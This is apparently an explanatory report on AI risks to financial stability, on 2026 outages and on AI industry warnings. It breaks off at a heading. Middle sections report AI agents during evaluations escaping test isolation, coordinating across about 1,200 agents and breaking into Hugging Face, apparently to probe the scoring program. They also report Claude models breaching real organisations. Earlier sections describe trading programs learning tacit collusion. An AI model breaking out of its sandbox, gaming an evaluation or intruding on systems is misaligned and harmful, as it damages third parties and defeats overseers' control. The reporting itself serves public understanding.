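In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follow the crowd when they trade. They gave the models a task from classic laboratory studies of herding, in which each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and then decides whether to trade. The models relied mostly on their private hints and herded less than human participants had. But when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, the models could be made to herd in cases where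 herding was profitable.

This is mildly reassuring about copying. But traders can also act alike without looking at each other, when they process the same news with the same model, and an experiment that gives each trader a different private hint removes much of that similarity by design. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira of the University of Florida, came closer to this second problem. It simulated a stock market in which AI agents traded with one another. The agents kept to the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warned that agents built on the same model might respond alike to similar instructions.

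Researchers have studied collusion more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that used Q-learning, a basic method in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would if they were competing, and shared higher profits, without communicating or being told to collude.

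The study found two causes. In some markets the programs learned something like a threat: if the price suggested that one of them had stopped cooperating, the others traded aggressively for a while and they all earned less. In noisier markets the programs learned badly. After a few unlucky results they permanently stopped trading aggressively, and because they all made the same mistake, they all profited from it. The second cause is harder for a regulator to deal with, because there is no agreement or punishment to find.

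Collusion of this kind would cost other investors money and make prices less informative, but that is different from causing a crash. Barr went further, saying that self-learning programs could learn to spoof, or to create bubbles and exploit them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* had raised a similar possibility in April 2025, that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Simulations support the idea that this could happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in a market with human supervisors, trading limits and competitors willing to take the other side of a trade.

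#### Faster bank runs

Depositors can also herd. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew about $42 billion in one day, mostly by phone and computer, and the bank failed the next morning. CNA reported Barr's warning that AI agents working properly for their owners could speed up such a run and overwhelm the usual safeguards. If thousands of customers have told an agent to keep their savings safe, the agents could move all their money within minutes of one alarming headline. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households would have no reason to join a run, but an agent might move their money anyway if its instructions were careless.

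### Dependence on a few suppliers

In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading for about ten hours on CME, the world's largest futures exchange. A month earlier a fault at Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, had cut customers off from several British banks and US trading apps. Neither case involved an attack or an AI system. Many firms had put essential services in the same place, so a local fault affected all of them.

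AI could add to this dependence. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed companies for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The top three suppliers made up 73% of all the outside cloud suppliers that firms named, and 44% of the outside suppliers of AI models. Only 2% of the firms' uses of AI made decisions with full autonomy, which limited the harm a faulty model could do at the time. These figures are two years old, and firms have had strong reasons to automate more since.

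A failing model may also be harder to notice than a failing data centre. When a server goes down, customers can't log in, as happened at some banks in November 2026, so the failure is obvious. If a supplier's update made its model slightly worse at recognising fraud, hundreds of banks might start refusing legitimate payments or accepting fraudulent ones, and each might spend days looking for the cause in its own systems.

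A bank can keep a second AI supplier in reserve, but this helps only if that supplier uses different data centres and the bank has already tested its procedures on the second supplier's model. California has proposed a kill switch, but an emergency order to shut down a dangerous model would also cause a sudden outage at every bank that used it. Such a power would be much safer if banks had to show beforehand that they could manage without any particular model.

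### A fall in AI share prices and debt

The investment boom could end badly even if AI is a great success. Investors need returns to arrive roughly when they expect them, and Barr pointed out that a technology can transform the economy without producing returns on that schedule. If investors lowered their expectations, AI companies would build fewer data centres, which would directly reduce economic output, and people who had lost money on shares would spend less.

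How far the losses would spread depends largely on debt. Companies borrowed more than $680 billion for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026). The share of such debt in new borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings has risen from less than 6% three years ago to about 31%. Publicly traded debt of this kind exceeds $1.1 trillion, and large private loans make the total hard to measure.

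The seven largest AI companies will probably owe more than $800 billion on their balance sheets by the end of the year. They also have over $3 trillion in other commitments, which Mint breaks down into more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts and nearly $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet.

The $3 trillion is the most that the companies could have to pay, not a forecast of losses, and much of it is rent over many years for buildings they may well use. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, Barr also noted that companies state these commitments without discounting future payments to what they are worth today, so the figures are not directly comparable with ordinary debt.

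#### Circular financing

Large cloud companies and makers of GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, have put more than $100 billion into AI laboratories and smaller cloud companies, which then spend much of the money on chips or computing from the same investors. In this "circular financing", the chipmaker records a sale that its own money paid for, and the arrangement lasts only if the company it funded eventually finds paying customers.

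Guarantees tie the companies together further. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $100 million to buy chips and offers the chips as security, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth at least $60 million if the lender has to sell them. If the borrower fails and the chips sell for $20 million, the chipmaker pays the lender the other $40 million. Used chips are most likely to be cheap when demand for AI has collapsed, so the chipmaker would probably have to pay when it is also selling few new chips.

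The Federal Reserve said that such arrangements could leave losses with the largest companies, which are best able to bear them, but that these companies might then be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show, Schroeder reported. Leaving the losses with these companies would help the lenders but hurt anyone who had bought the companies' shares as a safe way to invest in AI.

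#### Forced selling

Borrowing by investors can turn a fall in prices into a crash. A hedge fund, which is a lightly regulated investment fund, might own $100 million of shares after putting up $20 million itself and borrowing the rest, so its holdings are worth five times its own money. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $95 million and the fund's own stake is $15 million. To get back to five times its own money, the fund must cut its holdings to $75 million. That means selling $20 million of shares, about a fifth of its holdings, into a market that is already falling, which pushes prices down further and forces other funds to sell.

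Barr worried more about this than about bad debts. He said hedge funds appeared to be borrowing heavily, partly from large dealers. The biggest US banking groups also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint. However, this sum includes many safe borrowers, such as power companies that wouldn't go bankrupt just because a chip start-up did.

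#### The telecoms comparison

The Federal Reserve compares the AI boom with the telecoms boom, which ended in a crash. Spending since 2020 had not yet overtaken spending in the telecoms boom but might soon. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, noted in its summary of the Federal Reserve's report that the big cloud companies are in better shape than many telecoms firms were, because their strong cash flows meant they needed less debt, at least until this year.

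The comparison is less comforting when it comes to how long the assets last. Much of the optical fibre that telecoms companies buried went unused for years, but it still worked when demand caught up. Chips account for most of the cost of a data centre, and newer ones may make them obsolete within a few years. Substations and power lines will last longer, although in some places they too could go unused for years.

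The Bank of England reached a similar view in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big cloud companies, mostly as debt. The Bank concluded that losses on lending could make a fall in AI share prices more dangerous.

### Whom the Federal Reserve asked

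The November survey covered only 23 market professionals, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned in September and October. Twenty of them (87%) named AI-related risks, up from 50% in spring, and ten (43%) named cyberattacks, up from 20%. The spring percentages that news outlets reported are all multiples of five, which would fit a sample of 20. If so, ten people named AI in spring and four named cyberattacks.

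The rise is still too steep to explain by chance alone. Only 9% named AI in spring 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's series. In May 2026, AI was level with private credit (lending by funds instead of banks) and behind geopolitics and oil prices, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

The "AI-related" answers were about share prices, complicated financing and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity worries included attacks by sophisticated foreign groups and harm that advanced AI models might themselves cause, according to a passage of the report quoted in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Some of these professionals evidently also had loss of control in mind.

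That list doesn't include herding by trading systems or dependence on a few suppliers, so the 87% isn't evidence that investors fear runaway trading programs. The Federal Reserve did discuss similar trading models elsewhere in the report.

The survey also counts how many respondents mention a risk, not how likely or severe they think it is. According to Habertürk, respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt could have the most severe consequences, although fewer than half named either one. Cyberattack and geopolitics still came first in the Bank of England's survey earlier in the year, which is another reason not to treat the American figure as the view of financiers everywhere.

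### What financial authorities want done

The requests are more modest than the warnings, and none amounts to a proposed rule. In its November report, the Federal Reserve called for "close monitoring" of the links between AI companies, lenders and special financing vehicles. Barr said supervisors should keep watching how much banks have lent to clients with large bets on AI. He also wanted safeguards against collusion, manipulation and destabilising trading strategies. He said developers were struggling to make their models well controlled, precise, explainable and able to give the same result twice.

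International bodies have mostly asked for information. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities from the large economies but can't compel them to follow its recommendations. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it urged its members to fill gaps in their data on how firms use AI, check whether existing rules are adequate and improve their ability to supervise AI use.

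Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the board since July 2025, took his warning about AI to the G20 group of large economies in August 2026. He and other authorities want measures including coordinated testing of AI models before release. This would go well beyond monitoring because it would apply to AI developers, whom financial regulators don't normally supervise.

Testing AI models before release could help a good deal with cyberattacks. If banks and the authorities knew what a new model could break into, they could repair the weaknesses before criminals had the same tool. Testing would do less about herding, which depends on how many traders use a model and what they ask it to do. Testers can't observe either before the model is released. Testing would do nothing to prevent a fall in AI share prices, and a bad test result might start one.

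#### Rules already in force

Several binding rules cover parts of the problem, but most of them are older than the present alarm and apply to any computer system.

| Danger | Binding rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway selling | US circuit breakers, revised after 2010 | Trading in all shares halts if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day |
| Faulty trading programs | EU rules on algorithmic trading, since 2018 | Firms must test their programs and be able to cancel all orders at once |
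| Cyberattacks and outages | US incident notification rule, since 2022 | Banks must tell their regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours |
| Dependence on suppliers | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, since January 2025 | Banks must manage technology risks, and EU authorities oversee critical suppliers |

The European act goes furthest in regulating suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 companies as critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates.

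European law has therefore long required trading firms to install kill switches. These are much easier to build than the kill switch in California's proposals, because a trading firm knows where its program runs and can withdraw its orders. None of the rules in the table requires AI developers to test a frontier model before release or limits how many traders may rely on the same model.

#### Whether the existing safeguards are enough

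One argument against new rules is that these safeguards work regardless of the cause. A circuit breaker pauses trading in the same way whether people, simple programs or AI agents are selling. US exchanges used theirs four times during the pandemic sell-off in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Banks already have to plan for outages and attacks, whatever causes them. Special rules for AI might add paperwork and little safety, or encourage every bank to buy the same officially approved model, which would make herding worse.

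Parts of Barr's own speech support this view. He said he was less concerned about direct losses because debt still financed only a limited part of the boom, and he called the largest banks' high capital, their cushion against losses, a "bulwark against spillovers". He remained optimistic about AI in the long run and acknowledged that there might be no downturn, Asianet Newsable reported.

The argument is convincing for a repeat of the 2010 flash crash, because exchanges can pause trading and cancel absurd trades, and they have practised doing so. It is weaker where no exchange is involved. Nobody can halt withdrawals from a bank for 15 minutes without frightening its customers further. A pause also gives traders time to think, but it doesn't make bad loans more likely to be repaid.

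The debt is also growing outside the well-capitalised banks. Barr said that weaker AI companies were paying more to borrow and were turning to complicated loans secured on their chips. Supervisors have the least information about private deals like these, and investors may not learn where the losses are until they try to sell.

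## AI break-ins and infrastructure outages in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and the companies that built the agents admitted it. That autumn, supermarket freezers, email, flights and bank payments failed. Nobody has shown that an AI system acting on its own caused any of these failures, but many people connected them to the break-ins.

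### Break-ins by AI agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

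The agents reached Hugging Face's infrastructure and, according to OpenAI, targeted a database there for help with their evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, differed slightly in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), where it said it thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

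The direct harm was narrow, despite those alarming numbers. Hugging Face stores models and datasets for software developers, so even a long shutdown would not have interrupted anyone's water supply or pay. The legal consequences may be larger, since California has sued OpenAI over its testing, citing the incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*.

The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their own tests, and that Anthropic and Meta found breaches they hadn't known about. On 30 July Anthropic said that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during security tests it had set up wrongly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*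 (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have taken about three months to notice the earliest breach. That delay is a reason for caution about recent attacks whose author is unknown, because a developer may not yet know what its own agents did.

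The confirmed case closest to an essential service was OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, a health department website for Australia's public health insurance scheme. Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* dates the breach to September and mentions no interruption to patients' care or payments.

AI models escape from tests more often than they break into other people's computers. In November, Newsom's office referred to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments. An escape does not necessarily involve entering anyone else's computers, so this figure does not measure the number of victims.

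### The attack on supermarket freezers

Overnight into 12 October, attackers took control of internet-connected refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French shops and set them to defrost for long periods. Jeremy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Normandy, arrived that morning to find the freezers heating at 40°C. A fan in the fish cold room had reached 70°C. He got the equipment running again that day but threw away €3,000 worth of food, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

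France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets but had not endangered the food supply, according to El Nuevo Día's *Ciberataques afectan a cadenas de supermercados europeas* (2026). Coopérative U, a French chain, said attackers had hit 80 of its 2,000 stores, but most of these had kept their refrigeration working. Elsewhere, individual shops suffered tens or hundreds of thousands of euros in damage, Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) reported. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit is investigating the spoiled food and some reported fires.

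Three weeks later, on 2 November, freezers warmed up in shops from Sweden to Portugal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) lists nine affected countries. The second wave covered a wider area but hit far fewer shops in each place, including about 15 of Carrefour's 700 in Belgium and six of Coop's roughly 800 in Sweden.

The EU's food commissioner, Christophe Hansen, called the attacks a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply. A Belgian refrigeration company told AFP that it had begun securing its installations after the French attack but still had about 10% to fix, including some in the shops hit on 2 November (*Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal*, 2026).

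On the same day as the French attack, another food retailer, the Dutch company Ahold Delhaize, took some of its systems offline because of what it called a security issue. Its stores stayed open, but work stopped at several distribution centres. Dutch authorities found no sign of a link with the French attack, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.

#### Whether AI was involved

Nobody has established whether the freezer attackers used AI. No group has claimed responsibility, and iefimerida reported that nobody had asked for a ransom, so the motive is also unclear. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* reported that, as of early November, investigators had not publicly explained how the attackers got in.

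Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that an AI system might have acted alone. According to Rediff, he said an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused the French attack, which he compared with OpenAI's breach in Australia. He had no evidence that an experiment had caused it.

Cybersecurity specialists thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, said most of the affected systems were old products that no longer received security updates. An ordinary program can also change the same setting on hundreds of similar devices.

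AI may well make such attacks cheaper. According to UA.News, the security company Claroty said that reproducing the original flaws in Danfoss's equipment took it 28 minutes and cost $6. An attacker would therefore have needed to spend very little, though Claroty's result doesn't show what this attacker did.

The second wave also makes a laboratory accident a less likely explanation. A stray AI agent could conceivably spoil one country's frozen food while pursuing another task, but attacks on the same kind of equipment three weeks later look much more like a campaign by people. This is an inference from the pattern of attacks, and the inquiry could still overturn it.

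### The November outages

#### Email

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Most affected users couldn't open their Outlook mailboxes, though Teams chats and meetings worked for most of that time, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reported that users in 74 countries and territories reported problems to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services.

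The failure began in gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. A July update had introduced a bug that made processor cores wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they used machines with fewer cores, where the problem was less severe, as Constantin explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

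The bug did no visible damage for more than three months. Then an unrelated fault took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, and Teams moved its traffic onto the same gateway. When a server froze, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them. Losing 14 of every 100 servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and losing 80 would raise it to five times the usual level. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and those that engineers restarted failed again under the waiting traffic.

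Some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, and the Microsoft outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft 365 has some 430 million users, but that is not the number who lost their email.

#### Flights

At about 3.30 pm Eastern Time on Friday 13 November, radio and radar connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, banned departures nationwide at 3.54 pm and lifted the ban at 8.15 pm, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). This "ground stop" lasted four hours and 21 minutes, although some reports say five hours.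 It was the longest since the attacks of September 2001.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and all landed safely. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, but the ground stop did not directly cause all of them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Over three days the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

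The FAA quickly traced the trouble to two recently installed routers, devices that direct traffic across a network. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been replacing an old copper connection with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The router there began flooding the network, as did one in Amarillo, Texas, which L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier. Older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilized after L3Harris disconnected both sites and the FAA disabled the function that had caused the flood.

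#### Bank logins and other services

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble opening their accounts online, and some said their cash cards had stopped working. Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its premises and said customers still had access to their money. By about 6.30 pm Eastern Time, it said transactions were posting normally, IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reported. An FBI official traced the fault to a software release Chase made earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which cites Fox Business.

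The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* says Chase has more than 86 million customers, but nobody has published a figure for how many had problems. Customers of Wells Fargo, US Bank and Bank of America also complained. Chase said its bug had slowed other banks' transactions only when they involved Chase. If a payment from Bank of America to Chase gets stuck, the sender suspects Bank of America, so a fault at one bank can look like a failure of the whole banking system.

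Several smaller failures occurred on the same day or the next. Jagran Josh's *Apple, Microsoft, Banks and Airlines Hit By Tech Outages* (2026) reported that United Airlines delayed departures on Monday after an internal system failed for over 90 minutes, affecting about 945 flights. On Tuesday an internal update at Apple interrupted its App Store and music service. The hotel company Marriott had sign-in problems. WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reported that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, lost an internal network for classified messages during what the agency called routine maintenance.

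There were also real cyberattacks that month, which made it harder to reassure people. The Los Angeles Times mentions a far-reaching attack on websites of companies including Zoom, Salesforce and Equifax. An anonymous source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Tech outages are piling up* said someone had also breached an unclassified CIA system for collecting public information. Neither article attributes these attacks to an AI system acting on its own.

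### The dispute over the cause

On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House Homeland Security Committee that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", the Los Angeles Times reported. He said they were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Markwayne Mullin, who helped lead the government's response, was 98% confident that no adversary had caused them.

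Members of the committee doubted that so many failures in a row could be a coincidence, and colleagues in both parties had voiced similar concerns in the days before. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, wrote that Americans felt they weren't getting the whole story and that even as a member of Congress he felt the same. He and Mike Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, asked for briefings, though Lawler said some of the failures might be coincidental. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to President Trump, accused officials of lying.

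Clayton ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and Mullin spoke of adversaries trying to hack American systems. These official denials were narrower than they sounded, because neither description would cover an AI agent that had entered a network by accident during a test. Microsoft said more specifically that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage.

#### Later findings on the ground stop

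On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller and more critical account, which FedScoop reported in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault stopped the router from configuring itself properly, but he eventually forced the installation through. The router then sent a flood of signals along a backup copper line, which spread through the network to the control centres. Bedford presented these findings as preliminary.

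The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the equipment, says its device worked as configured. L3Harris says it has asked the manufacturer for a software change, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said on 1 December that it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

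L3Harris, its supplier and Duffy all have interests to protect. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network, its supplier wants to sell more equipment, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. However, all three trace the start of the flood to the installation, and none has blamed an intruder or an AI system. Their agreement is fairly convincing, since L3Harris in particular would have gained a great deal if it could have blamed a hacker.

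#### Whether AI contributed indirectly

Clayton attributed the timing of the outages to companies upgrading their systems much more than usual, partly because AI tools were finding flaws that needed patches. Senator Warner made a similar argument about rushed updates.

Clayton's explanation does not fit the ground stop well. L3Harris was replacing the copper line because the old connection was due to be discontinued, according to MeriTalk, not because an AI tool had found a flaw. Microsoft's bug came from a fix, but the company did not tell reporters what the fix was for. The purpose of Chase's software release is also unknown. AI-driven patching may have contributed to some of the failures, but the published evidence does not yet connect it to any of these three.

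### Why people suspected AI

Before most of these failures, posts on social media warned of a "cyberapocalypse" on 17 November, in which hackers would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet for three months. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reported that when Apple and the National Security Agency had problems that day, users took the outages as confirmation of the rumour. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* reported that some people in the United States and Britain panicked and bought generators and emergency supplies.

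People who couldn't log in to their bank had some reason to suspect AI in particular. Four months earlier, hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company, and OpenAI had taken days to realise that the agents were its own. Bad configurations, such as wrong router settings, are a much more common cause of outages, but people know far fewer stories about them.

A company can often say within hours that it sees no sign of an attack, but it needs longer to find out what went wrong. Microsoft gave customers a preliminary report after about three days, and Bedford gave an account of the ground stop after 18 days. Until then, the public had a series of denials with little evidence to support them.

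Coincidences are also easy to underestimate. Suppose that outages big enough to make world news happen 25 times a year, at random and independently of one another. That is an average of 0.48 a week. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives the chance of three or more in one particular week as

1 − e^(−0.48) × (1 + 0.48 + 0.48²/2) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

The chance that at least one week in a year has three or more is 1 − 0.987^52, or about 49%, so one such week is weaker evidence that something is wrong than it looks.

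The rate of 25 a year is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 12 a year, the chance of such a week falls to about 9%. The calculation also leaves out causes that outages share, such as a rush of updates across many companies. But once people are watching for outages, journalists report small ones that they would otherwise ignore. A sign-in problem at Marriott would probably not have made international news in an ordinary week.

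### What evidence would settle the cause

To determine the cause of an outage, investigators have to find out what broke, what triggered the failure and whether anyone had unauthorized access. Records of recent changes are usually the best place to start. In the FAA's case, the flood began at a site where a technician was installing a router that day.

Engineers can then remove the suspected cause and see whether the fault stops, as it did when L3Harris cut off the two sites. They can also try to reproduce the failure away from the live network, which is why FAA staff examined the equipment in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida.

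An attacker can trigger an existing bug on purpose, so even after finding a bug, investigators need the logs that record who connected to the system and what commands they gave. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over network logs he had asked for. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November, Travel Noire reported. An independent investigator with full access could settle that dispute and would be more believable than a contractor checking its own work.

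To show that an AI agent was responsible for a break-in, investigators need the AI developer's logs as well as the victim's. The victim's logs can show that the intruder worked very quickly, but ordinary automated programs are quick too. The developer's logs can show what its agents were doing at the same time. If the times, addresses and commands in the two sets of logs match, there is little doubt that an agent was responsible.

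This method is limited when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because no developer has logs of its use. Investigators might then identify the attacker's machine without ever learning whether a person or an AI system was directing it. This could happen with the freezer attacks, particularly if the old controllers kept few records of the commands they received.

The evidence on the November outages varies in strength. Microsoft published a detailed explanation of both the sudden collapse and the slow recovery, but it was investigating itself. The account of the ground stop comes from several parties with conflicting interests. For the Chase outage, the public has only a short statement from the bank and a second-hand remark from an FBI official.

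### The events compared

The table covers two questions about each event. Food counts as an essential service here, although the freezer attacks did not threaten any country's overall food supply.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Was an AI acting without authorisation confirmed? | Was an essential service interrupted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Yes, by OpenAI | No |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April; first disclosed 30 July | Yes, by Anthropic | None reported |
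| Breaches found by Meta | Disclosed after the Hugging Face attack | Yes, by Meta | None reported |
| Australian Medicare portal | September | Yes, attributed to OpenAI | None reported |
| French supermarket freezers | 12 October | No, attackers unknown | Partly, at some of 700 stores |
| Freezers in at least nine countries | 2 November | No, attackers unknown | Partly, at a small share of stores |
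| Microsoft email | 12–13 November | No, Microsoft ruled it out | Yes, including some hospital services |
| US ground stop | 13 November | No, preliminary finding of a bad installation | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | No, the bank blamed a software bug | Yes, for some payments |
| United Airlines | 16 November | No | Yes, briefly |
| Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency | 17 November | No | Not for the general public |

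No event has a yes in both columns. The freezer attacks are the most likely to change that, because nobody has identified the attackers and AI developers have been slow to discover their own agents' break-ins before. The ground stop and the Microsoft outage are very unlikely to change it, because engineers have found an ordinary fault that explains each one.

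## How warnings from inside the industry reached the public

Between late July and mid-September 2026, people in and around the AI industry issued four widely reported warnings. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, and then technology, security and finance companies published another. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in a post on X, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Only the companies' letter dealt mainly with services such as hospitals and water, and none of the warnings discussed a market crash at length.

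### The employees' letter

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

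Their statement does not mention power, water, hospitals, banks or markets. Its only evidence is the companies' beliefs about their own progress, which outsiders can't check.

Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Meta, gave more concrete evidence in a personal comment. She cited two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents had found and exploited flaws in real software. OpenAI's agents were being tested on ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

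The signatories did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for not spelling out the full danger, because this let people with different views sign. The omission also left readers to imagine the danger themselves.

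OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore not a revolt by staff against their employers. OpenAI said in a statement, carried in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

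### The companies' letter on hospitals and water plants

More than 100 companies put their names to OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on 27 August. They warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were under threat, and that far larger and more sophisticated attacks would come within months, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *Giganţii din industria tehnologiei cer o "reacţie globală" în urma atacurilor cibernetice*. The warning was about people using AI to carry out attacks, not AI acting on its own.

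Many of the signatories were financial companies, including Visa, Mastercard, Citi, DTCC (which settles most US share trades) and The Clearing House (which runs payment systems for large American banks). But the examples AFP quoted were all public services and internet infrastructure.

The companies cited familiar weaknesses as evidence, such as old bugs, badly configured systems and outdated software, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Journalists added more dramatic evidence. CBS News reported a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company that had signed the letter, that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window*, relaying Axios, described an attack on US water systems that apparently used a program written by AI. These additions could easily lead a reader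 to think that the letter itself had documented a wave of attacks.

AFP noted that the companies made no firm commitments, set no timetable and asked for no new law. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the large Chinese AI companies did not sign.

### Coxon's resignation

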